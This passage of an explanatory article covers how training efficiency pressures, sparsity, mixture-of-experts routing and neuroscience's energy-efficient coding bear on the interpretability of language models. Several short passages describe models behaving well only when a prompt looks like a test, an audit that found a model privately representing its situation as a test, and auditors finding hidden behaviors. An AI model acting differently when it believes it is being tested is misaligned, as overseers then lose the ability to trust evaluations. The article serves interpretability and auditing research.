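# How efficiency pressures in training affect the interpretability of AI models

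## What are efficiency pressures, and how is interpretability measured?

A neural network learns by adjusting its numerical parameters until it performs well on a task, such as predicting the next word of a text. It has a limited number of dimensions in which to hold information, and its designers may also penalize it for active units, connections or the length of its written reasoning. An efficiency pressure is anything in training or design that limits or penalizes a model's use of a resource. Most of these pressures are meant to save computation, but a few exist because researchers hope that a network with fewer working parts will be easier to understand.

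Interpretability is the effort to find out what a model has learned and why it acts as it does. It matters to auditors, who have to judge whether a model is safe to use. Auditors can test behavior quickly and cheaply, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that such tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. The tests also don't show which internal mechanism produced a good answer. A model would pass them even if it behaved well only when a prompt looked like a test.

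### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Within a layer, an attention module moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately:

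MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the residual stream at one position. The matrix W₁ turns it into a longer vector, σ applies a nonlinear function to each number in that vector (the simplest choice, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero), and W₂ returns the result to the original length. The terms b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. Each number in the longer vector is the activation of one neuron. Many recent models use gated neurons, which multiply two such numbers, so their activations can be negative or positive.

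Activations change with every token, but weights, the entries of matrices such as W₁ and W₂, stay the same once training ends. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a single number that measures how badly the model is doing. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For a single token, the loss is 0 if p is 1 and 0.69 if p is 0.5. Designers who want something besides good prediction can build it into the architecture or add an auxiliary loss, a second term that grows when the model uses too much of some resource.

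### Features, neurons and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually adopt the working hypothesis that each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and that the activations are roughly a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers a model toward refusing requests, for example, may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

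The easiest case for an auditor would be one feature per neuron. A neuron of that kind is monosemantic. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, and the stock example, which Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, repeat, is a neuron that responds both to cats and to cars. People often treat polysemanticity as proof of superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. It is not, and two neurons are enough to show why. Suppose a layer represents two features in this way (0.71 is 1/√2, rounded):

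neuron 1 = 0.71 × cat + 0.71 × car

neuron 2 = 0.71 × cat − 0.71 × car

A cat alone produces the activations (0.71, 0.71), and a car alone produces (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the two directions are at right angles, since 0.71 × 0.71 − 0.71 × 0.71 = 0, so adding the two activations and multiplying by 0.71 recovers the cat value without interference from the car. The layer has no superposition because it represents only two features in two dimensions. An auditor looking at individual neurons would find the features mixed together, but could separate them by rotating the axes 45 degrees.

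With a third feature, the directions cannot all be at right angles in a plane, so the best the layer can do is space them evenly, 120 degrees apart. A cat at full strength then produces a false reading of −0.5 on each of the other two features. This arrangement is called superposition, and the false readings are interference, which often does little harm if the features seldom occur together. With three features and two neurons, at least one neuron has to be polysemantic. Superposition therefore produces polysemantic neurons, but they can also come from features that sit at an angle to the neurons or, as Bereska and Gavves note, from noise during training that spreads one feature over several neurons. This matters for efficiency pressures because giving a model more dimensions might reduce superposition but still leave its features out of line with its neurons.

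Researchers look for circuits to explain what a model does with the features it represents. A circuit is a small part of a network that can reproduce one behavior on its own. In a well-known circuit, two attention heads (units of the attention module) work together to continue a repeated pattern. If "Ms. Okafor" appeared earlier in a text, the circuit raises the probability of "Okafor" after the next "Ms."

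### The pressures, by resource

Seven resources account for most of the pressures that researchers have studied.

| Resource | What makes it scarce | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Designers fix the number of dimensions and neurons before training | Saving computation |
| Activity | A penalty on active units, or a rule that keeps only the strongest | Saving computation in some models, interpretation in others |
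| Connections | Training with most weights at zero, or deleting weights afterward | Interpretation in the first case, mostly computation in the second |
| Weight size | Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step | Better performance on new data |
| Experts | A router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks | Saving computation |
| Even hardware use | A penalty on sending too many tokens to the same experts | Saving computation |
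| Tokens | A cap or penalty on the length of written reasoning | Saving computation and time |

The purpose of an efficiency pressure affects its form. A designer who wants speed needs zeros where a chip can skip them, and does not care whether the remaining parts are understandable. A researcher who wants a readable model may accept one that is slower or less accurate. Barez and colleagues class sparsity meant to make a model readable as interpretability by design, and they note that it lowers accuracy, although larger models can recover some of the loss. Evidence that sparsity designed for interpretability helps auditors therefore does not necessarily apply to the sparsity in commercial models.

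Much of that commercial sparsity comes from the mixture of experts (MoE), a design that replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, set out how it works. A small network, the router, gives every expert a score for the incoming vector x. The layer keeps the experts with the highest scores, converts those scores into positive weights gᵢ(x), and adds up the weighted outputs:

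y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

The sum runs over the selected experts only, and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. All other experts have a weight of zero, so the model can skip them. The active share is the number of experts used per token divided by the total, so a smaller share means sparser routing. The share is 0.25 in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of its eight experts, and about 0.06 in the newer Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some designs add a shared expert that processes every token, and most need an auxiliary load-balancing loss to keep the router from overusing a few experts.

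### Measuring how readable a model is

No instrument measures interpretability directly. Researchers use stand-ins, and a pressure can look helpful on one of them and harmful on another.

k-sparse probing asks how few neurons an observer needs in order to detect a concept. Herbst and colleagues, who used it to compare MoE models with dense ones (models that run all their neurons on every token), began with 58 concepts and collected 5,000 tokens for each, half with the concept and half without. For each neuron they took the average activation on both halves and computed the difference. They kept the k neurons with the largest differences, for values of k from 1 to 64, and trained a simple classifier that saw only those. A quarter of the tokens, which they had held back from training, supplied the score. If one neuron does almost as well as 64, the model has concentrated the concept in one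 place.

Concentration is only part of what "monosemantic" means, though. A neuron that responds to both LaTeX brackets and the names of rivers would get an excellent score for brackets as long as few rivers were among the other tokens. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. In MoE models, the probes are also limited to the tokens that the router sent to the expert in question, which are already partly sorted. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), tested how this sorting affects a related measure, how few distinct tokens set off a neuron's strongest activations. In two MoE models, grouping the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did.

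A standard polysemanticity score can overcount the concepts a neuron responds to when a word has more than one meaning. If a neuron responds to "bank" in sentences about loans and about rivers, the score counts two concepts, although the neuron may simply respond to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated the two explanations with pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. In all nine models tested, sentences with the same word and different meanings activated more similar sets of neurons than sentences with different words and the same meaning. The practical size of the error is less clear. After Ait Hou and Hwa's correction, only 6.5 to 10.4 percent of the neurons that the standard score had flagged in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, no longer counted as polysemantic, but they regard that as a lower bound.

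Ablation tests what neurons do by switching them off, whereas probes and polysemanticity scores measure what neurons respond to. Setting a neuron to zero is a crude form of ablation. A neuron whose activation is always near 5 may supply a constant that later layers rely on, and removing that constant disrupts computations unrelated to the neuron's information. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a dataset, which removes the variation but keeps the constant. Ait Hou and Hwa used mean ablation on GPT-2 neurons that respond to one sense of a word. Ablating the neurons for a word's second sense raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the first.

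A small effect under ablation is weaker evidence than a large one, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for the missing part. A neuron can therefore matter in normal operation but seem dispensable in the test. Replacing many neurons' activations with their averages at once can also produce a combination of activations that never occurs on real text.

Researchers also use ablation to measure circuit size. They pick a behavior, ablate as much of the network as they can while keeping the loss on that behavior under a fixed limit, and count what remains. The limit matters because a tiny circuit that reproduces half of a behavior is no simpler than a large one that reproduces all of it. Comparisons between models therefore make sense only at matched fidelity, when each circuit reproduces its own model equally well. Even at matched fidelity, the measured size depends on what researchers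 choose to count.

A larger model can be sparser than a smaller one, in that it needs a smaller share of its neurons per token, and still need more neurons in total. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 7.8 percent of expert neurons in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model on each token. The loss rose by 2.9 percent, which they took as a sign that the model is already sparse. inneratom-ai then compared 23 models at the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number seems more relevant than the share for an auditor who has to go through the neurons, since the largest model has about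 twenty times as many to read.

A small circuit may also be hard to understand. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced a single token, which is much less than explaining a plan carried out over several pages of text.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they suspect that neurons are the wrong units for interpreting a model. An SAE is a separate network trained on a finished model's activations. It approximates each activation vector x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, x ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ. Its training loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on the number or strength of the active coefficients fᵢ. Each dictionary entry is called a latent and is an estimate of one feature. In the two-neuron example above, a good SAE would find the two diagonal directions. The sparsity penalty applies only to the SAE and leaves the model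 unchanged, so a dense model can have a sparse description.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives an incomplete description of a model's activations. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the real activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually made a language model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Latents can also mix meanings as much as neurons do. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18 to 36 percent of the latents active on ambiguous words, depending on the layer and model, did not separate the words' senses, and a dictionary four times the size did no better.

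Because there are thousands of neurons or latents to describe, researchers use language models to describe them. One model reads passages that strongly activate a unit and writes a short explanation. A second model uses the explanation to predict which passages, from a set unseen by the first model, will activate the unit. The explanation's score is the accuracy of these predictions. Tigges and colleagues report 95 percent accuracy at distinguishing random text from passages that activate a neuron. This is an easy test, however, and their other tests are harder. In one, a model simulated each neuron's strong activations token by token from the explanation alone, and using these simulated activations repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

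Explanations can still miss what a unit does. Ait Hou and Hwa describe an SAE latent automatically labeled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale" that was active on 47.5 percent of all inputs, far too many for such a narrow category. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in a Llama model that is active in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, and the automatic description of those inputs never mentions John, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely.

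Examples like this have reopened the question of how polysemantic neurons are. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a Goodfire essay from October 2026, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative). In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Newer models and better tools explain part of the increase, but Cammarata acknowledges that the figure also depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job. Such scores are comparable between two models only if the same definition and cutoff are used for both.

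All of these methods need a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper points to a growing number of similar cases in AI, in which probes, SAEs and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. A claim that some pressure made a model more readable is much stronger if the same method finds less in an untrained copy.

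### What auditors use in practice

The measures above mostly serve the goal of fully explaining a model's mechanisms in terms of features and circuits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pursued that goal for years but has now made it secondary. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that a complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. The team now favors work that can help safety immediately or within about 18 months, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less for auditors to read. Tools that read activations already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described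 a similar shift at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

One such translator is the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, the second turns the description back into a vector, and training rewards the pair when this vector matches the original. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the team checked its findings with independent methods.

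Older tools are also still in use. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), auditors start with a transcript that shows worrying behavior and look up which SAE latents were active, such as those for distress or awareness of being tested. The work is slow because an SAE handles one token at a time, even a short transcript can yield thousands of activations, and many latents track only syntax or word choice. Single neurons are also back in limited use. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that they helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had hidden in open models.

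These tools do not all benefit from the same efficiency pressures. A pressure that makes each neuron respond to fewer unrelated concepts, or makes circuits smaller, directly helps an auditor who reads neurons or traces circuits. It might do little for a natural language autoencoder, which takes the whole activation vector as input and does not need individual neurons to be interpretable.

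## What does neuroscience predict when energy is scarce?

Neuroscientists have studied efficiency pressures for much longer than AI researchers have, because brains have a limited energy supply. In *Metabolically Efficient Codes in The Retina*, Balasubramanian and Berry (2001) report that the human brain makes up 2 percent of body mass but uses 20 percent of daily energy intake. Theories based on this energy limit predict that neurons should fire rarely. Under further assumptions, they also predict that each neuron should respond to a single variable, which would help an auditor who reads neurons. The two predictions are separate because a neuron that rarely fires could still respond to several unrelated variables.

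### From redundancy to sparse codes

The earliest version of the theory concerned a shortage of nerve fibers. In 1959 Horace Barlow argued that the retina removes redundancy from an image before sending it to the brain, so that a limited number of fibers can carry as much new information as possible. Neighboring points in an image usually have similar brightness, so a fiber for each point would mostly repeat what its neighbors carry. Barlow soon extended the argument, now called efficient coding, to other senses. *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) traces how later work changed the theory. Around 1990, Atick and Redlich accounted for noise and found that some redundancy is worth keeping in dim light, because smoothing over neighboring points reduces the noise. Real retinal cells change with the light level in the same way.

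Removing correlations between pairs of points leaves a lot of structure in an image, especially edges. David Field argued in 1994 that a sparse code could exploit this structure. In such a code each unit is silent for most inputs and fires strongly when its preferred pattern appears. Two years later Olshausen and Field trained a sparse code on small patches of natural images by minimizing

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

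Here x is the patch, written as a list of pixel values, D is a dictionary of patterns, and z lists how much of each pattern to add. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values in z and multiplies the total by a weight, λ. Training alternates between finding the best z for the current dictionary and improving the dictionary for the current z. The learned patterns were short edges at particular positions and angles, similar to those that activate simple cells in the primary visual cortex.

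A sparse autoencoder's loss has the same two parts, with a model's activations in place of pixels. Field based his argument for sparsity on the statistics of images, not on how much energy neurons use. Sparsity also has a drawback. When Ramos and colleagues compared four ways of turning images into sparse strings of zeros and ones, the methods that best preserved the similarities between inputs produced less sparse strings.

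### What a spike costs

Neurons communicate with brief electrical pulses called spikes. In 1969 Barlow used the phrase "economy of impulses" for the tendency of successive stages of the nervous system to convey equivalent messages with fewer spikes. Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, also took into account the energy neurons use. A neuron that can either fire or stay silent conveys the most information if it does each half the time, but this is wasteful when firing uses much more energy than silence. They showed that the more energy firing uses relative to silence, the less often an efficient neuron should fire.

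Spikes use a lot of energy. Ramos and colleagues cite a 1998 estimate that sending one bit takes about 10,000 molecules of ATP (the molecule that cells use as fuel) at a chemical synapse, and between 1 and 10 million with spikes. *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) attributes 47 percent of signaling energy in rodents to spikes, 34 percent to the effects of the neurotransmitter glutamate on receiving cells, and 13 percent to maintaining the resting voltage. The BioNumbers entry *ATP usage on signaling in rodents* lists their figures per cell. Each spike and its effects on other cells use about 710 million ATP molecules, and a neuron firing four times a second uses 3.29 billion per second in total. Subtracting the spikes leaves about 440 million per second for the resting voltage, so one spike uses as much energy as maintaining that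 voltage for 1.6 seconds.

From this energy budget, Attwell and Laughlin predicted that at most 15 percent of neurons would be active at once. In 2003, Peter Lennie estimated well under 1 percent. Both calculations rest on assumptions about how much energy each process uses, and one of those assumptions has since changed a lot. Researchers had assumed, based on the squid giant axon, that a spike lets in four times the theoretical minimum of sodium, which the cell must then pump out. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) corrected the figure to 1.24 times for the mammalian cortex. This cut action potentials' share of signaling energy to 21 percent and raised that of receiving synapses to 50 percent. Firing rarely still saves energy, because spikes also trigger energy use at synapses. About 80 percent of signaling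 energy, all but the part that maintains the resting voltage, depends on how often neurons fire.

### Information per unit of energy

A general version of the problem treats a neuron as a sender of symbols, such as silence, a single spike or a burst of four. Symbol j costs energy Eⱼ, and the neuron uses it with probability qⱼ. Balasubramanian, Kimber and Berry, in *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing*, consider two goals. An animal in a hurry, such as a cheetah chasing a gazelle, should get the most information it can at a given average energy. An animal that is exploring at leisure should maximize information per unit of energy:

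(−Σ qⱼ ln qⱼ) / (Σ qⱼEⱼ)

The numerator is the average information per symbol when there is no noise, and the denominator is the average energy per symbol. The ratio is highest when qⱼ = exp(−βEⱼ), where β is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose silence uses 1 unit of energy and a spike uses 10. The formula then gives silence a probability of 0.835 and a spike a probability of 0.165, so the neuron should fire about one time in six. It sends an average of 0.65 bits for 2.5 units of energy, or 0.26 bits per unit. A neuron that fired half the time would send a full bit but use 5.5 units, or 0.18 bits per unit.

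If noise often makes the receiver mistake one symbol for another, using that symbol wastes information. Mathematically, this loss has much the same effect as extra energy use, so an efficient neuron should avoid noisy symbols as well as those that take a lot of energy.

Balasubramanian and Berry tested this on 12 cells from the retinas of tiger salamanders. They estimated that such a cell would send the most information at around 100 spikes per second, but it fires only 1 to 5. They showed the retinas a flickering screen, repeated each sequence 30 or 60 times, and measured how reliably each moment of flicker produced a burst of the same size. A simulation of the cell's electrical currents indicated that the energy a burst uses rises in proportion to its number of spikes. They then used the theory to predict how often each burst size should occur, with one adjustable number, the energy a spike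 uses relative to silence.

The predictions fit the data well. Large bursts were rare, as expected from the energy they use, and single spikes were rarer in cells where they were unreliable. A model without energy use did not predict the shortage of large bursts, and a model without noise did not predict the shortage of small ones. The main weakness is that the relative energy use of a spike was estimated from the fit and varied widely among cells of the same type. Cells with a low estimate did fire more, as the theory requires, but this is not a fully independent check because the fit used the number of spikes in each burst.

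Even a perfect fit would explain only how often a neuron fires, not what its firing represents. A neuron could follow the optimal distribution exactly while responding to a mix of unrelated variables.

### How an energy cost can give each neuron one factor

The link between energy and what a neuron responds to comes from Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*. They consider a set of factors, which are properties that can vary separately, such as an animal's position and the position of an object. Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the factors plus a baseline:

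zⱼ = Σₖ Mⱼₖeₖ + bⱼ

A firing rate cannot be negative, so the baseline bⱼ has to keep zⱼ at zero or above for every combination of factors. Energy use is each neuron's average squared activity, summed over all neurons. Whittington and colleagues hold the total variance of the activities fixed, because otherwise a population that never fired would use the least energy.

Two factors are enough to see the effect. Let e₁ and e₂ be independent, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The obvious code gives each factor its own neuron:

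z₁ = e₁ + 1

z₂ = e₂ + 1

The mean squared activity of a neuron is its variance plus the square of its average. Here that is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 per neuron, or 8/3 in total. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees, so that both neurons respond to both factors:

z₁ = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 + √2

z₂ = (e₁ − e₂)/√2 + √2

The variance of each neuron is still 1/3. But when both factors are −1, the first neuron's signal falls to −√2, so its baseline has to rise to √2. The second neuron needs the same baseline because its signal falls to −√2 when e₁ is −1 and e₂ is 1. Each neuron's energy is now 1/3 + 2 = 7/3, and the total is 14/3. The mixed code uses 75 percent more energy to carry the same information.

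The general proof follows the same steps. If every factor has variance σ² and runs from −a to a, and the total variance of the neurons is C, the lowest possible energy for a given set of weights is

(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

The first term is the same for every code. The second is zero only when each neuron responds to at most one factor, so these are exactly the codes that use the least energy. Several neurons may respond to the same factor.

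The result depends on both the penalty on energy use and the requirement that activity not be negative. If activities could be negative, neither code in the example would need a baseline, and both would use the same energy, 2/3.

A sparsity penalty is not a substitute for these constraints. In simulations by Whittington and colleagues, penalizing the absolute size of activities did not separate independent continuous factors, and the example shows why. Without baselines, the two activities in the separate code have an average absolute size of 1/2 each, or 1 in total. The total in the rotated code is 0.94, so the penalty slightly favors mixing. For categories, the penalty favors one neuron per category, because only one category is present at a time. A cat represented as (1, 0) has a total absolute activity of 1, while a cat represented as (0.71, 0.71) has 1.41. In the simulations, both the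 sparsity penalty and the biological constraints separated categories. Many features of text, such as "this text is in French", are closer to categories than to continuous factors, which is a reason to expect activity penalties to separate features better in language models than the result on continuous factors suggests.

Whittington and colleagues also trained networks that did not receive the factors directly. One set received only blends of six independent factors and was trained to predict other blends. The hidden neurons came to represent single factors when training included all the constraints, but not when it left one out. In deeper networks whose inputs were a nonlinear function of the factors, only the later layers separated the factors. An image model trained with the constraints separated the properties of simple 3D scenes about as well as models designed for that purpose, and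 often better.

The published proof for networks that see only blends contained an error, which Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted. The corrected version assumes that each neuron responds linearly to the factors, and the result fails without that assumption. The counterexample uses four neurons. Two of them carry the positive and negative parts of (e₁ + e₂)/√2, and the other two do the same for (e₁ − e₂)/√2. None needs a baseline, because each neuron is simply silent for half of its range. The total cost is 2/3, while the best linear code with equally large read-out weights costs 4/3. (The linear code cost 8/3 above because its read-out weights were smaller.)

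All four neurons in the counterexample respond to both factors. Splitting e₁ and e₂ themselves into positive and negative parts would keep the factors separate and use the same energy, 2/3. ReLU neurons can produce either code, so minimizing energy does not favor one over the other. For nonlinear networks, then, the claim that limiting energy separates factors is supported by experiments but has not been proved.

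### Which combinations occur

Real variables are seldom independent. At the extreme, suppose e₁ and e₂ always move together. The separate code still uses 8/3 units of energy. In the rotated code, the second neuron has nothing to represent and can stay at zero, while the first has a variance of 2/3 and a squared baseline of 2, so the total is also 8/3.

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the advantage of separate neurons depends mostly on which combinations of values ever occur. The advantage therefore need not shrink steadily as the factors become more correlated. Suppose the factors move together 90 percent of the time and independently otherwise. They are strongly correlated, but occasionally both reach −1, or one reaches −1 while the other reaches 1. The baselines have to cover those cases,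 so the rotated code's energy use is still 14/3.

The opposite can happen with uncorrelated factors. Suppose |e₁| + |e₂| never exceeds 1 and every allowed combination is equally likely, so the two factors are never extreme together. Separate neurons still need baselines of 1 and use 7/3 units of energy. Rotated neurons, which mix the factors, need baselines of only 0.71 and use 4/3 units.

Dorrell and colleagues turn this into an exact condition for networks that reconstruct their factors linearly. Measure each factor sⱼ from its average, with the sign chosen so that its minimum is no farther from zero than its maximum. The cheapest code then has one factor per neuron if and only if, for every set of weights w,

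(min Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

The minima are over the whole dataset, and the angle brackets stand for an average. The left side contains the squared baseline of a neuron that mixes the factors, with a correction for correlation, and the right side contains the squared baselines of separate neurons. The strength of the penalty on large weights does not appear on either side, so changing it does not change which kind of code is best. Removing a single data point can, however. When Dorrell and colleagues removed one in an experiment, the best code switched from separate to mixed.

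The same pattern appeared in less artificial networks. In one task, a network received an image with one lit pixel and had to output which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. With ReLU neurons and penalties on activity and weights, separate neurons encoded region and position. Removing the corners of the data, where both values were extreme, made individual neurons encode both. Removing the diagonal, or adding correlations that left the corners in place, disrupted the separation much less. An image autoencoder with heavily penalized weights behaved similarly.

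The theory also accounts for a puzzling difference between two 2019 experiments on grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves. In the first, rewards distorted the grid, so that cells responded to a mixture of position and reward. In the second, rewards rotated the grid, but the cells still represented only position. Rewards were more likely in some places than others in both experiments, so statistical independence cannot explain the difference. But the first experiment kept the possible reward sites fixed for a whole day, while the second included periods with randomly placed rewards, so every combination of position and reward could occur. Dorrell and colleagues trained networks on simulated rooms with different shares of fixed rewards. The networks kept position and reward in separate neurons unless every room had fixed rewards.

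Rare combinations matter this much partly because the theory requires perfect reconstruction. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, points of very low probability no longer affected the best code. Ordinary training also allows some error, so a combination that appears once in a billion tokens would probably not keep two features in separate neurons.

### Mixed neurons in the cortex

Many neurons in the cortex do respond to combinations of variables, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. In 2013 Rigotti and colleagues argued that such neurons in the prefrontal cortex matter for complex tasks because they let later neurons compute more with a simple weighted sum. For example, if two factors e₁ and e₂ can each be −1 or 1, no weighted sum w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + b can make a later neuron fire only when they differ. The sum's values for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) average to b, and so do its values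 for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no threshold puts both matching pairs on one side and both differing pairs on the other. If an earlier neuron responds to the product e₁e₂, the later neuron only needs to detect when that product is −1, which happens exactly when the factors differ.

The benefit comes from nonlinear mixing. The rotated code in the earlier example lacks it, because any weighted sum of its neurons is also a weighted sum of the original factors. In the four-neuron counterexample, adding the neurons for the positive and negative parts of (e₁ + e₂)/√2 gives its absolute value, which is 1.41 when the factors match and 0 when they differ. Splitting each factor separately uses the same energy but does not solve the problem. So when mixed and unmixed codes use equal energy, the mixed code can still be better for the task.

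Several parts of the brain show evidence of useful mixing. In fruit flies, Kenyon cells combine their inputs almost at random and expand the number of dimensions roughly tenfold, which may allow a simple read-out to control behavior. Some entorhinal neurons respond to both position and velocity, and Dorrell and colleagues accept that these are truly mixed, since they help update the animal's estimate of its position.

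Dorrell and colleagues point out that saving energy can itself produce mixed neurons when some combinations of values never occur. Researchers may also see mixing that isn't there if they overlook a variable. In one simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron represented one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have concluded that the neurons for the third responded to a mixture of those two. Auditors face the same risk when they test a neuron against an incomplete list of concepts.

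Whittington and colleagues suggest that the animals' training also matters. An animal that has practiced a few types of trial many times can treat each type as a category, and its neurons then look mixed when analyzed by factor. Tasks that require new combinations of familiar factors should favor separate neurons. Their deep networks also suggest how mixed and separate neurons can coexist, with mixed neurons in the layers that do the nonlinear work and separate ones near the output.

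### Which assumptions hold in artificial networks

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, explain the appeal of these constraints in terms of symmetry. In a simple network, one can often rotate a layer's activities and adjust the weights so that the computation stays the same. Every neuron then responds to something different, so studying single neurons reveals little about the computation. Requiring firing rates to be nonnegative prevents this rotation, and penalizing energy use prevents rescaling. They argue that this makes the brain a more interpretable network than people often assume, and they see a parallel with the interpretability of AI models. They concede that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated", especially for abilities such as vision, where nobody knows the brain's algorithm.

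Artificial networks meet only some of the conditions behind the theory.

| Assumption | In brains | In artificial networks |
|---|---|---|
| Activity is never negative | True of firing rates | True of ReLU neurons, but not of gated neurons or the residual stream |
| Activity has a cost | Spikes use ATP | Only if designers add a penalty |
| Strong connections have a cost | Synapses take up energy and space | Weight decay acts as a similar cost |
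| There are enough neurons for the factors | Plausible for a few task variables | Doubtful for a language model |
| Neurons respond linearly to the factors | Varies between areas | Most plausible near the output |
| Extreme values occur together | Depends on the environment | Depends on the training data |

The brain and AI models differ most in how their energy use depends on activity. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, note that conventional chips carry out every operation regardless of connection strength, so inactive or redundant weights save nothing in practice. A mixture-of-experts model does save computation by skipping experts, but a selected expert does the same amount of computation whether its neurons are nearly silent or strongly active. Skipping experts therefore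 doesn't penalize the high baseline activity that, in the theory, makes mixed neurons use more energy. Adding a standard activity penalty would discourage high baselines, but it would match the brain's energy use only roughly because it treats all neurons alike. In the brain, half of the signaling energy goes to receiving synapses, so a spike uses more energy the more cells it reaches.

Even in a model with such a penalty, the argument is weaker if activations can be negative, as they can in the residual stream. A squared penalty there would be the same for separate and rotated features, for the same reason that both codes had a penalty of 2/3 when activity could be negative.

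The theory also requires at least as many neurons as factors. One experiment by Whittington and colleagues easily met this condition, with six factors and 188 hidden neurons. But a language model may have to represent far more features than it has dimensions, in which case it can't give every feature its own neuron, however much energy it uses.

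## Does a limited number of dimensions force models to mix features?

A network with more features than dimensions can either mix them or leave some out. Which option gives the lower loss depends mostly on how often the features occur and how much each one matters. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this choice in a network small enough to understand almost completely, and much of the later theory builds on that model.

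### Compressing features and recovering them

The input to the toy model is a vector x of n features. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter vector h of m numbers and then tries to recover x:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature back along the direction in which it stored it. Training adjusts W and the constants b to minimize the average of

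L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Nothing in this loss rewards or penalizes mixing as such.

In one experiment, a small network had to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When all the features were always present, it stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

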